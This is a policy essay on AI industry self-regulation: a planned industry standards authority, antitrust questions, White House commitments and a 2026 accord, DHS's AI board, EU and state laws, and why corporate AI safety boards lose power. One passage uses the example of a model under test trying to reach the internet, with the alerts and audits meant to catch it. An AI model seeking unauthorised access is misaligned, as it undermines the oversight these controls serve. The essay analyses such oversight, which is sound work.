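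The Trump administration's plan to create an AI regulator by executive order stalled after officials had circulated a draft, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

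### The companies' own standards authority

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), a body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises the reporting. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what SAFA could do to a member that broke the rules.

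SAFA would thus be modeled on FINRA in name but lack FINRA's main source of power. It might still improve on the Frontier Model Forum. Its planners want it to define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, which would make broken promises easier to see. Certified auditors would also give outsiders some of the evidence that Responsible Care lacked. Research on ISO 14001 suggests that such audits could help even without large penalties, if customers or insurers cared about the certificate.

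Its independence would depend on who ran it. 李 lists Paul Christiano among the possible scientific advisers, though some of the people named had not been approached. Christiano sits on OpenAI's safety committee, so he would be advising on standards for a company he already helps oversee. Musk's place on DeepMind's ethics board raised a similar difficulty in 2015. Christiano could still be a good choice, since few people know the subject better.

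Meta is the most obvious gap in SAFA's coverage. Zuckerberg wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and the planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta's models. If SAFA persuaded the public that AI was becoming safer, Meta would benefit without contributing. If SAFA delayed its members' models, Meta could also win their customers. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and governments sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

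### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, which can include delaying a product. The companies have therefore asked whether they need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former enforcers are mostly sceptical of the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

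Kanter is probably right about much of what the Frontier Model Forum does. Under guidance from 2014, companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks, but the guidance does not settle whether rivals may agree on when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

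Punishing a company that refuses to join carries a separate legal risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a reason or a hearing. The exchange had legal duties to regulate its members, but no government agency could review this decision. No agency would oversee SAFA at all. If its members agreed to stop dealing with a careless developer, the developer could sue them for an illegal boycott. Exclusion seems to be the penalty that matters most in self-regulation, but the law makes it the hardest one for rivals to use without the state.

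Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law limits joint safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for it than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Justice Department has offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, and it can review a proposed arrangement before it begins. A company that wants a joint delay could submit a proposal for review, which would show whether the law or the companies' reluctance was the main obstacle.

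### Capture by the largest firms

A self-regulator can favour its biggest members by writing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or by enforcing reasonable rules too gently.

In late November 2026, Sacks made the first complaint about Amodei's newer plan, which asks Congress to mandate audits and let the government block training and releases. He called it "regulatory capture" and said that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs while makers of small custom models could not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which answers much of this objection. But the three companies behind SAFA would help decide where the frontier begins, and some critics fear that the threshold will shut open-source developers out of the process. A generous exemption also carries risk, because small models can be dangerous when anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

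FINRA's history illustrates the other danger, that an oversight body may not fully use its legal powers. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which works for lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label.

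FINRA's rules require its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, yet Nguyen and colleagues report concern that a board's priorities can still drift towards the industry. They compare an AI body funded by its members to the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the banks whose investments they rated. They propose that money from AI companies should pay for shared testing equipment but never for writing the standards, and that independent institutions should run the tests. The companies would lose control over the definition of a safe model, so their response to the proposal would be a good indication of whether they want to be regulated or only to appear regulated.

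## What happens when a government convenes the industry?

A government can bring rival companies together and ask them to make the same promise on the same day, so that none has to move first. The US government has tried this several times since 2023. It obtained safety promises from 16 companies, put the heads of leading AI developers on an advisory board, and signed an accord with six companies in September 2026. None of these arrangements included a penalty for a company that did nothing. The board lost its members after less than nine months, and no official had the job of checking the 2023 promises. Laws in California, Illinois and the European Union create binding duties, although some of their penalties are small compared with the value of a product launch.

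### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to President Biden's White House. They would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about dangers with governments and one another. They would also empower their trust and safety teams and protect their models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All of them intended to keep the promises until laws covered the same subjects. White House officials said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that they would pursue bipartisan legislation, but Congress has not passed a general AI safety law.

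*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the conduct of the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight promises. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed in about three-quarters of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff in December 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

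These scores measure what each company published about itself. A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, and the average was 17%, but a company has good reason not to publish details that could help someone steal them. Another passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, which doesn't fit the scores listed for individual companies. Some high scores are also too high. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that produced neither passed automatically.

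Only Google and Inflection earned the point for showing that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. OpenAI, which dissolved its Superalignment team during the period studied, did not. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium linked to the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, which they did by letting the institute test their models.

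The study can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The companies that signed first scored highest, but they were probably already doing the most about safety. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they have changed. The White House did not ask for such a report in 2023.

After the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises under Donald Trump. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some, including Inflection, said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office but did not cancel the companies' promises. He had little reason to, since no official was enforcing them.

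### The Homeland Security board

Biden's executive order, issued in October 2023, also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to create the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. On 26 April 2024 the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, named its 22 members, whom Help Net Security's *DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board to protect critical infrastructure* lists in full. Thirteen ran large companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, and the heads of Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. The other nine were researchers, civil rights leaders and public officials, such as the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle.

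Mayorkas chaired the board without a vote and could appoint or dismiss members as he liked. The Department of Homeland Security, citing the sensitivity of the subject, exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public. Secrecy is reasonable when members are discussing how someone might attack a power grid, but the exemption also kept outsiders from seeing what advice the chief executives gave about their own industry.

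Critics focused on who had been chosen. Maginative's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders* warned of regulatory capture, because many members could profit from the board's advice. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, warned more specifically that companies that keep their models private could recommend against open models on safety grounds and gain customers as a result. Mayorkas had deliberately excluded social media companies, which kept out Meta, then the leading provider of open models and the most obvious company to defend them.

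Some critics also doubted that the members meant the same thing by AI. Delta's chief executive was thinking of software that predicts turbulence, which has little in common with ChatGPT. Mayorkas defended his choices by saying the board needed the people who were developing the technology. His argument had some merit, since the board was supposed to give practical advice and could not regulate anyone.

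### What the board left behind

The board first met in May 2024 and planned to meet every quarter. On 14 November, nine days after Trump won the election, it published its main work with the department, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The framework divides safety work among cloud companies, AI developers, the owners of infrastructure, civil society and the public sector, as Akin explains in *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). Cloud companies should vet their suppliers, for example, and developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities.

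All of this was voluntary, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) still thought the guidance was more targeted and practical than earlier federal frameworks. The board's membership probably helped, because the people dividing up the work included the heads of companies that would be asked to do it. Membership also gave those companies a say in how much responsibility fell on them and how much on their customers.

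The department ended all its advisory memberships in January 2025. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The same order removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* reported that any new members would probably have to restart the inquiry. The AI board lost less at the time because it had already published its framework.

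In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security formally terminated eight bodies, including the AI board. It called them "discretionary" committees, which means that no statute required them to exist. The department relied partly on the section of law that Mayorkas had used to create the AI board, so a later secretary could undo his decision. If Congress had required the board by statute, the department could not have closed it this way.

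In 2026 the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* still listed the board's framework. But AI has changed a great deal since November 2024, and the board no longer exists to recommend revisions. The department never required companies to report whether they followed the framework, so it is unclear whether any power company or AI developer acted differently because of it.

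### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration began with a similar approach but less publicity. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. They finished by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies a few days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

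On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The one-page accord describes four layers of control and, unlike the August framework, is public.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date set on 3 December 2026 | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and unintended access to computer systems | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Agreed |
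| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and oversee repairs | Meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | An aim only |

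Suppose a model under test tries to reach the internet. The controls should raise an alert, and the internal team should make sure somebody responds. The auditor should test whether the controls would catch the next attempt. If management leaves the fault in place, the directors on the committee should find out and ask why. OpenAI would have benefited from a second layer of oversight in June 2026, when its staff let a test continue despite an alert.

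The committee of directors is the only layer that would count as a safety board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord does not specify how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord therefore sets a lower standard than OpenAI already meets, since OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but a higher one than most AI companies' published policies met in 2025.

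The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not law. It names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalties. MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* reported that he expected the companies to help police one another. In other voluntary schemes, however, competitors have rarely punished each other. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 promises, are not among the six signatories.

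The text suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same ideas, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Supporters of the bill could present the accord as a first draft, while opponents could argue that it makes a law unnecessary.

### Deadlines and aims

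The four goals had no dates until 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. CNA (2026) quoted the White House's statement that the companies "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January. A Chinese-language report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), described setting up these committees as a firm commitment. The White House's own wording is better evidence, and under it a company whose committee did not meet by then would not have broken a commitment.

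Even the firm dates leave the companies a lot of freedom. They have to announce a timetable for internal controls by 31 December, but the controls don't have to be working by then. IT之家 reported that officials and companies had not fully defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), which makes the industry's own association responsible for much of the detail. Regular meetings between competitors carry legal risk, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

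It is too early to know whether the companies will meet these dates. When ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) in November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The president's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February, 120 days after he announced the group. Its report could compare the companies' promises with their actions, but the group is not required to make that comparison.

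The accord may have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company for deceiving the public, and it has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in a voluntary privacy agreement between the United States and Europe. An AI company that falsely claimed to have completed an audit would run a similar risk. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. But the FTC would need a clear and false statement, and it would be hard to prove that a company had never aimed to hold a meeting.

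### Who chooses and pays the auditors

The December statement has the companies hire their own auditors, and presumably pay them too. The accord gives the government no part in choosing or approving the auditors, and it does not require them to publish their reports. It also does not specify whether managers or the independent committee should appoint the auditors.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this the accord's critical gap. Two companies could both claim to have been independently assessed, even if one auditor had tested everything and the other had examined a few controls it had helped design. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties and outside review of their work. The loophole she describes is real, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules.

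The accord also accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, which widens the gap. OpenAI could argue that its embedded assessors meet this requirement, even if they can't read the company's internal messages. An accountant might insist on seeing such records but not understand the model.

Company-paid audits can work when someone else checks the auditor. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, a 2002 US law set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The law also banned those auditors from selling many other services to the same clients, and it moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. The accord already asks each company to have an independent committee, so the signatories could let that committee choose the auditor without waiting for Congress.

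### What happens to a company that refuses

The closest comparison to the accord is the European Union's AI Act, because the European Commission also convened the industry. The Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, and published the code in July 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code describes one way to comply with the Act, so a company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's requirements and prove it by other means.

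Since August 2026 the commission has been able to fine a company that makes general-purpose models if it breaks the rules, withholds documents or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue, that would have been nearly $5 billion. The commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the company doesn't choose its own examiner. But these powers are new, and a company facing a large fine would probably fight it in court for years.

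SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes a company's voluntary policy legally binding while the policy is in force, but the company writes the policy and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. A developer could therefore legally drop an inconvenient promise, as long as it did so before breaking it.

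In October 2026 California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This partly addresses Desai's complaint, because customers could tell a qualified auditor from an unqualified one. But validation alone does not make anyone hire these auditors. A developer that refused would face consequences only if a customer, an insurer or another law required a validated audit.

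Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits starting in 2028. A developer that refuses will then be breaking the law, and a state official, rather than its customers, can be expected to respond. Whether that persuades a company to comply will depend on the size of the penalty and how readily the state imposes it.

The size of a fine can decide whether a company keeps its safety promises. Suppose both SB 53 and the EU's Act cover Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier examples, and that skipping three months of promised tests would break both. Running the tests would delay the launch at a cost of $40 million, while Larkfield puts the expected cost of bad publicity from skipping them at $20 million. A 50% chance of a $1 million fine in California raises the expected cost of skipping the tests to only $20.5 million, so Larkfield launches. But with annual sales of $2 billion,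 it could also face a European fine of up to $60 million. A 50% chance of paying that raises the expected cost to $50.5 million, so Larkfield waits. A law with a small fine may still help by making violations public, but the fine alone won't stop a profitable launch.

### Public bodies can weaken too

The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and, citing two unnamed former officials, that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

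The consortium that earned all 16 companies a point for sharing information has also changed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, started it in 2024 with about 200 members, and it later grew to about 280. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements. In 2026 it dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and invited new members on a first-come, first-served basis. The consortium still has groups working on testing and on chemical and biological security, so the new name doesn't prove it will do less.

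Members of Congress asked in August why the testing centre had stopped publishing, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give it more money. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and funding. It could get both more money and political pressure. More money would let it test more models, but outsiders would learn little from the tests unless it began publishing again.

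## Which explanation of the failures fits the record?

Commentators give five main explanations for the failures of AI safety boards, and none fits every case. Companies may never have meant the boards to bind them. Owners may have a conflict of interest and take back control once a decision is worth a lot of money. Poor design may have left the boards too weak. The boards may have lost the support of staff, members or a new government. Critics may also exaggerate the failures, because companies followed some of the advice and moved some of the work elsewhere. Conflict of interest best fits the bodies that faced a costly decision, and lost support explains most of the others.

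### Ethics washing and pre-emption

In slides for the European Parliament (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He was a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers. The final guidelines contained no "red lines", or uses of AI that the group would rule out completely. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that another member, Ursula Pachl, blamed the head of the technology lobby association Digitaleurope for this, and that the head declined to comment.

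Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) made a similar charge against companies, calling ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'". Wagner described a member of DeepMind's ethics team who kept telling a conference how ethically the company behaved, and who blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

If safety boards are for show, we would expect companies to announce them when they fear new laws or bad publicity, give them little power, and close them when they stop helping the company's image. Google's council fits this pattern well, but Joanna Bryson, who had agreed to serve on it, did not believe it was for show. She told O'Brien and Lerman, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, that companies like Google worry about liability and want to prove that they tried to build their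 products properly. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, published in Daily Nous, raises a similar suspicion about ethics boards on research projects, which seem to exist mainly to satisfy compliance rules. A company with this motive would want a board that left a good paper trail but would not need one that could stop a product.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is a real and growing problem. But she criticises "ethics bashing", which treats moral philosophy as a public relations tool and dismisses it. Her point applies to boards, because a company's bad motive for creating one does not make its members' reasoning worthless. The Axon board's report on armed drones would be just as useful to a legislator if Axon had created the board only for good publicity.

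Metzinger called the European guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but also the best in the world on the subject, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Five years after the guidelines, the European Union adopted the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright. If companies hoped the guidelines would prevent binding law in Europe, that did not happen.

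### Do voluntary rules weaken support for laws?

Pre-emption works only if voluntary rules make people less eager for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked how much people supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary industry plan and asked again. The plan might require containers with 70% or 30% recycled content, and either all companies or half of them would join.

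Even modest plans made all three groups less likely to want strict laws. According to Malhotra (2019), the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. In the team's simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company adopted a weak plan, and 4% when every company adopted a strong one.

One company's ethics board is therefore a poor way to avoid regulation. Promises by a whole industry, such as the White House commitments of 2023, should work much better. Avoiding regulation is a more plausible motive for those joint schemes than for Google's council or Axon's board, which probably had more to do with each company's own reputation. However, these experiments concerned the environment, and people may have reacted more strongly to a plan they had just read about than they would to years of news reports.

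By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019) found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that when companies announced they had voluntarily adopted a practice, support for a law requiring it could increase, although the effect depended on people's politics. The two findings may be compatible, because Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws stricter than the voluntary plan, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice. If the same is true of AI, safety boards could make it easier to pass a law requiring every developer to have one, but harder to pass a law letting a regulator block releases.

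Research on AI gives only limited support to the idea of pre-emption. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that they generally preferred public regulation to self-regulation, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Trust in technology firms was not significantly linked to support for regulating AI, which makes it less likely that boards reduce the demand for laws by making companies look trustworthy. Voluntary rules might still slow a law down, since a formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

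### Conflict of interest

An owner can easily promise to share control over decisions that are still minor or far away, but has a reason to take control back when those decisions become important to the business. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a version of this at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, where ethical reviews stayed in place under competitive pressure but lost influence over decisions. Faster development leaves less time for review, reviewers can't take their concerns to anyone able to stop a product, and responsibility is spread among engineers, lawyers and policy staff.

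Frimpong distinguishes this "ethics suppression" from ethics washing, which concerns the image a company presents to outsiders, and from badly designed oversight that could never have worked. This suggests asking whether a board had any influence to lose. Google's council never had any, but Axon followed much of its board's advice for three years before it announced the school drones, so ethics suppression describes the Axon case better than ethics washing does.

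Frimpong's study can't show that competition caused the loss of influence, because all four companies faced intense competition and the study has no company under less pressure to compare them with. The dates also count against the AI race as the only explanation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* traces that race to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By then DeepMind's ethics board had stopped meeting, its health panel and Google's council had closed, and most of Axon's board had resigned. A broader conflict of interest can still explain some of these cases, since Google considered AI central to its products by 2016.

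Fried and Reiter think the safety arrangements themselves create the conflict. The abstract of their paper, reprinted on LexBlog, describes a "built-in conflict" at OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed" people decide how much profit to give up. On this view, an owner who takes back control may be protecting investors from guardians nobody can dismiss. This could be a good reason to limit a board, but the argument still supports the prediction that the board will lose its power when its decisions become expensive.

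### Poor design

Schuett and colleagues make the most detailed case that better rules could prevent many failures. Wagner, best known for his attack on ethics washing, also listed six minimum requirements for a serious approach to ethics. He wrote that companies should involve outsiders early and regularly, allow independent external oversight, explain their decisions and keep to a stable set of standards. They should also not use ethics to replace people's rights, and should say what happens when their commitments conflict with the law.

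Axon's board met several of Wagner's requirements, but Axon still announced the school drones without proper consultation. None of the requirements obliges a company to obey its board. Liz O'Sullivan, who left the AI company Clarifai over its work for the Pentagon, told O'Brien and Lerman that companies with powerless boards seem to be "doing it for the press of it all". Someone who accepts the design explanation would answer that the next board should have more authority.

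If poor design is the main cause, companies that learn from a failure should build a stronger board the next time. Axon instead replaced its board with a weaker council. OpenAI strengthened its Safety and Security Committee, but the company needed California and Delaware to drop their objections to its restructuring, so it is hard to tell how much it would have conceded without that pressure.

### Lost support

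If boards usually end because the people they depend on withdraw their support, some should collapse even when no expensive decision is at stake, as Google's council did. Google's employees already knew that protest could work, since O'Brien and Lerman report that the company had dropped a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video after employees objected. The Homeland Security board also fits this explanation, because the new administration was not reacting to any decision by the board.

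In other cases, a loss of support better explains how a board ended than why it did. Axon's members resigned because the company had ignored its promise to consult them. In 2023, OpenAI employees defeated the directors with a letter threatening to leave, but conflict of interest was probably part of the reason they signed it, because many had a financial interest in keeping Altman.

### Overstated failure

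Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took the most optimistic view in 2019. He considered ethics boards "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but thought there was not yet evidence that they worked and noted that chief executives would decide which suggestions to follow.

If this view is right, a board's influence will outlast it or someone else will take over its work with similar authority. Axon's decision to disconnect its social media tool is an example of lasting influence. The work of OpenAI's dispersed safety teams might have continued elsewhere, but the company has not published enough to show that it did.

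The advice that companies kept following mostly cost them little money, as Axon's promise on face matching did at the time. Microsoft may be an exception, since Horvitz said it gave up sales because of Aether's advice.

### The cases compared

The last column of this table lists the explanation that would have given an observer the best reason to expect each event. Several cases fit more than one explanation.

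| Body | Decision at stake | Power held | What ended or sidelined it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2014 ethics board | None yet; its remit was future AGI | Reported contractual control of AGI | It stopped after one meeting | Poor design |
| DeepMind's proposed board as a separate company | Google's access to DeepMind's technology | Never granted | Talks ended in 2021 | Conflict of interest |
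| DeepMind's health panel | Moving health work into Google | To publish | Google took over the division | Conflict of interest |
| Google's council | None | To be consulted | Staff petition | Lost support |
| Axon's ethics board | Armed drones for schools | To publish | Axon announced the drones without proper consultation | Conflict of interest |
| OpenAI's nonprofit directors in 2023 | Who should run OpenAI | To dismiss the chief executive | Staff threatened to leave | Lost support |
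| Homeland Security's board | No company decision | To be consulted | A new administration | Lost support |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Rules on speech and fact-checking | Binding on posts; advisory on rules | Meta changed the rules by itself | Conflict of interest |
| Anthropic's trust | The pledge to pause | To be consulted; minority of directors | Anthropic dropped the pledge | Unclear; trustees' view is private |
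| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Releases and training | To halt a release | Nothing known | Unclear; decisions are private |
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Sales in Israeli-controlled territory | Contract they could enforce in court | Unilever transferred the sales rights; a later owner changed the bylaws | Conflict of interest |

Conflict of interest is the best explanation in five of the eleven cases, and the evidence weakens it in three. Axon is the least certain of the five, because Smith was reacting to a school massacre as well as developing a product. Meta's rule change probably had as much to do with politics as with sales.

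Ethics washing is not the best fit in any row, partly because it predicts which boards will be weak better than it predicts when they will end. It fits Google's council almost as well as lost support does, since the company closed a body that had become an embarrassment. Outsiders can't choose between these two explanations without knowing why Google created the council.

### Where the explanations disagree

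Ethics washing and poor design would both produce weak boards, so finding another weak board doesn't help decide between them. A company's response to a proposal for a stronger board is better evidence. Suleyman reportedly scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a director on the health panel. Anthropic, however, volunteered to let its trust elect a majority of its directors, although investors can undo the arrangement with a large enough vote. The claim that companies never meant to bind themselves is therefore too broad, though it may be true of some.

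The two explanations, poor design and conflict of interest, differ most clearly in what they predict when a strong board faces a costly decision. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier examples, gives its board a veto in its charter, a staff, ten years of funding and members whom the company can't remove. The board then vetoes a model worth $2 billion. If poor design caused the earlier failures, we would expect Larkfield to accept the veto and leave the board alone. If conflict of interest caused them, we would expect Larkfield to look for a way around the veto, such as asking shareholders to amend the charter, moving the model to a sister company, or waiting for the members' terms to end.

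Both explanations can be partly true. Good design increases what a company expects to lose by overriding its board, while commercial success increases what it loses by obeying. The rules that stopped Larkfield from launching when a delay cost $70 million would fail if a delay cost $500 million. A board with the same powers could therefore be strong enough when a company is small and too weak ten years later.

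Ben & Jerry's is the closest real case, and both sides can cite it. The independent directors lost their authority after a decision that was expensive for the owner, as the conflict-of-interest explanation predicts. Defenders of better design can reply that the directors had no control over the company's staff, no protected terms and too little warning to stop the transfer. This reply is fair, but it could excuse almost any failure, because a failed board will always have lacked something. The design explanation is testable only if its supporters say, before a board fails, which features they consider sufficient.

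OpenAI's committee could provide such a test if it publicly refused a release that the company wanted. If OpenAI complied, that would be good evidence for the design explanation, particularly if the committee still had the same powers several years later. If OpenAI complied but soon asked the states to accept a weaker committee, conflict of interest would look like the better explanation.

### Limits of the evidence

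Eleven cases are too few for the totals to mean much, and they are not independent, since four involve Google or its laboratory and two involve OpenAI. The table's explanations were also chosen after the outcomes were known, which makes it easy to find a good fit. Another person could reasonably reclassify Axon's board as a case of lost support, or DeepMind's health panel as a case of poor design.

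Visible failures are probably over-represented too, because a mass resignation makes the news and a committee that quietly persuades engineers to change a product does not. As a made-up example, suppose 40 companies have safety boards, and ten of the boards fail publicly while the other 30 do useful work in private. If reporters hear about every failure but only one in ten of the successes, they will know of ten failures and three successes, and the failure rate will look like 77% instead of 25%. The bias could also run the other way, because some boards stop meeting without anyone outside noticing. DeepMind's did, and the public learned of it only years later.

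Secrecy makes the strongest boards the hardest to judge. Outsiders can't distinguish a board whose veto deters risky plans from one that approves everything, so OpenAI's committee can't be classified in the table.

Companies that give boards real power may have been different from the start. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic set up its trust voluntarily. If either company behaves more cautiously than its competitors, its founders' values could explain both the caution and the board. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the heavier polluters, which could have made a useful programme look ineffective.

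Comparing companies before and after a law forced the same oversight on all of them would partly solve this problem, because the companies would not have chosen the oversight. The safety audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will allow a similar comparison, although for auditors rather than boards.
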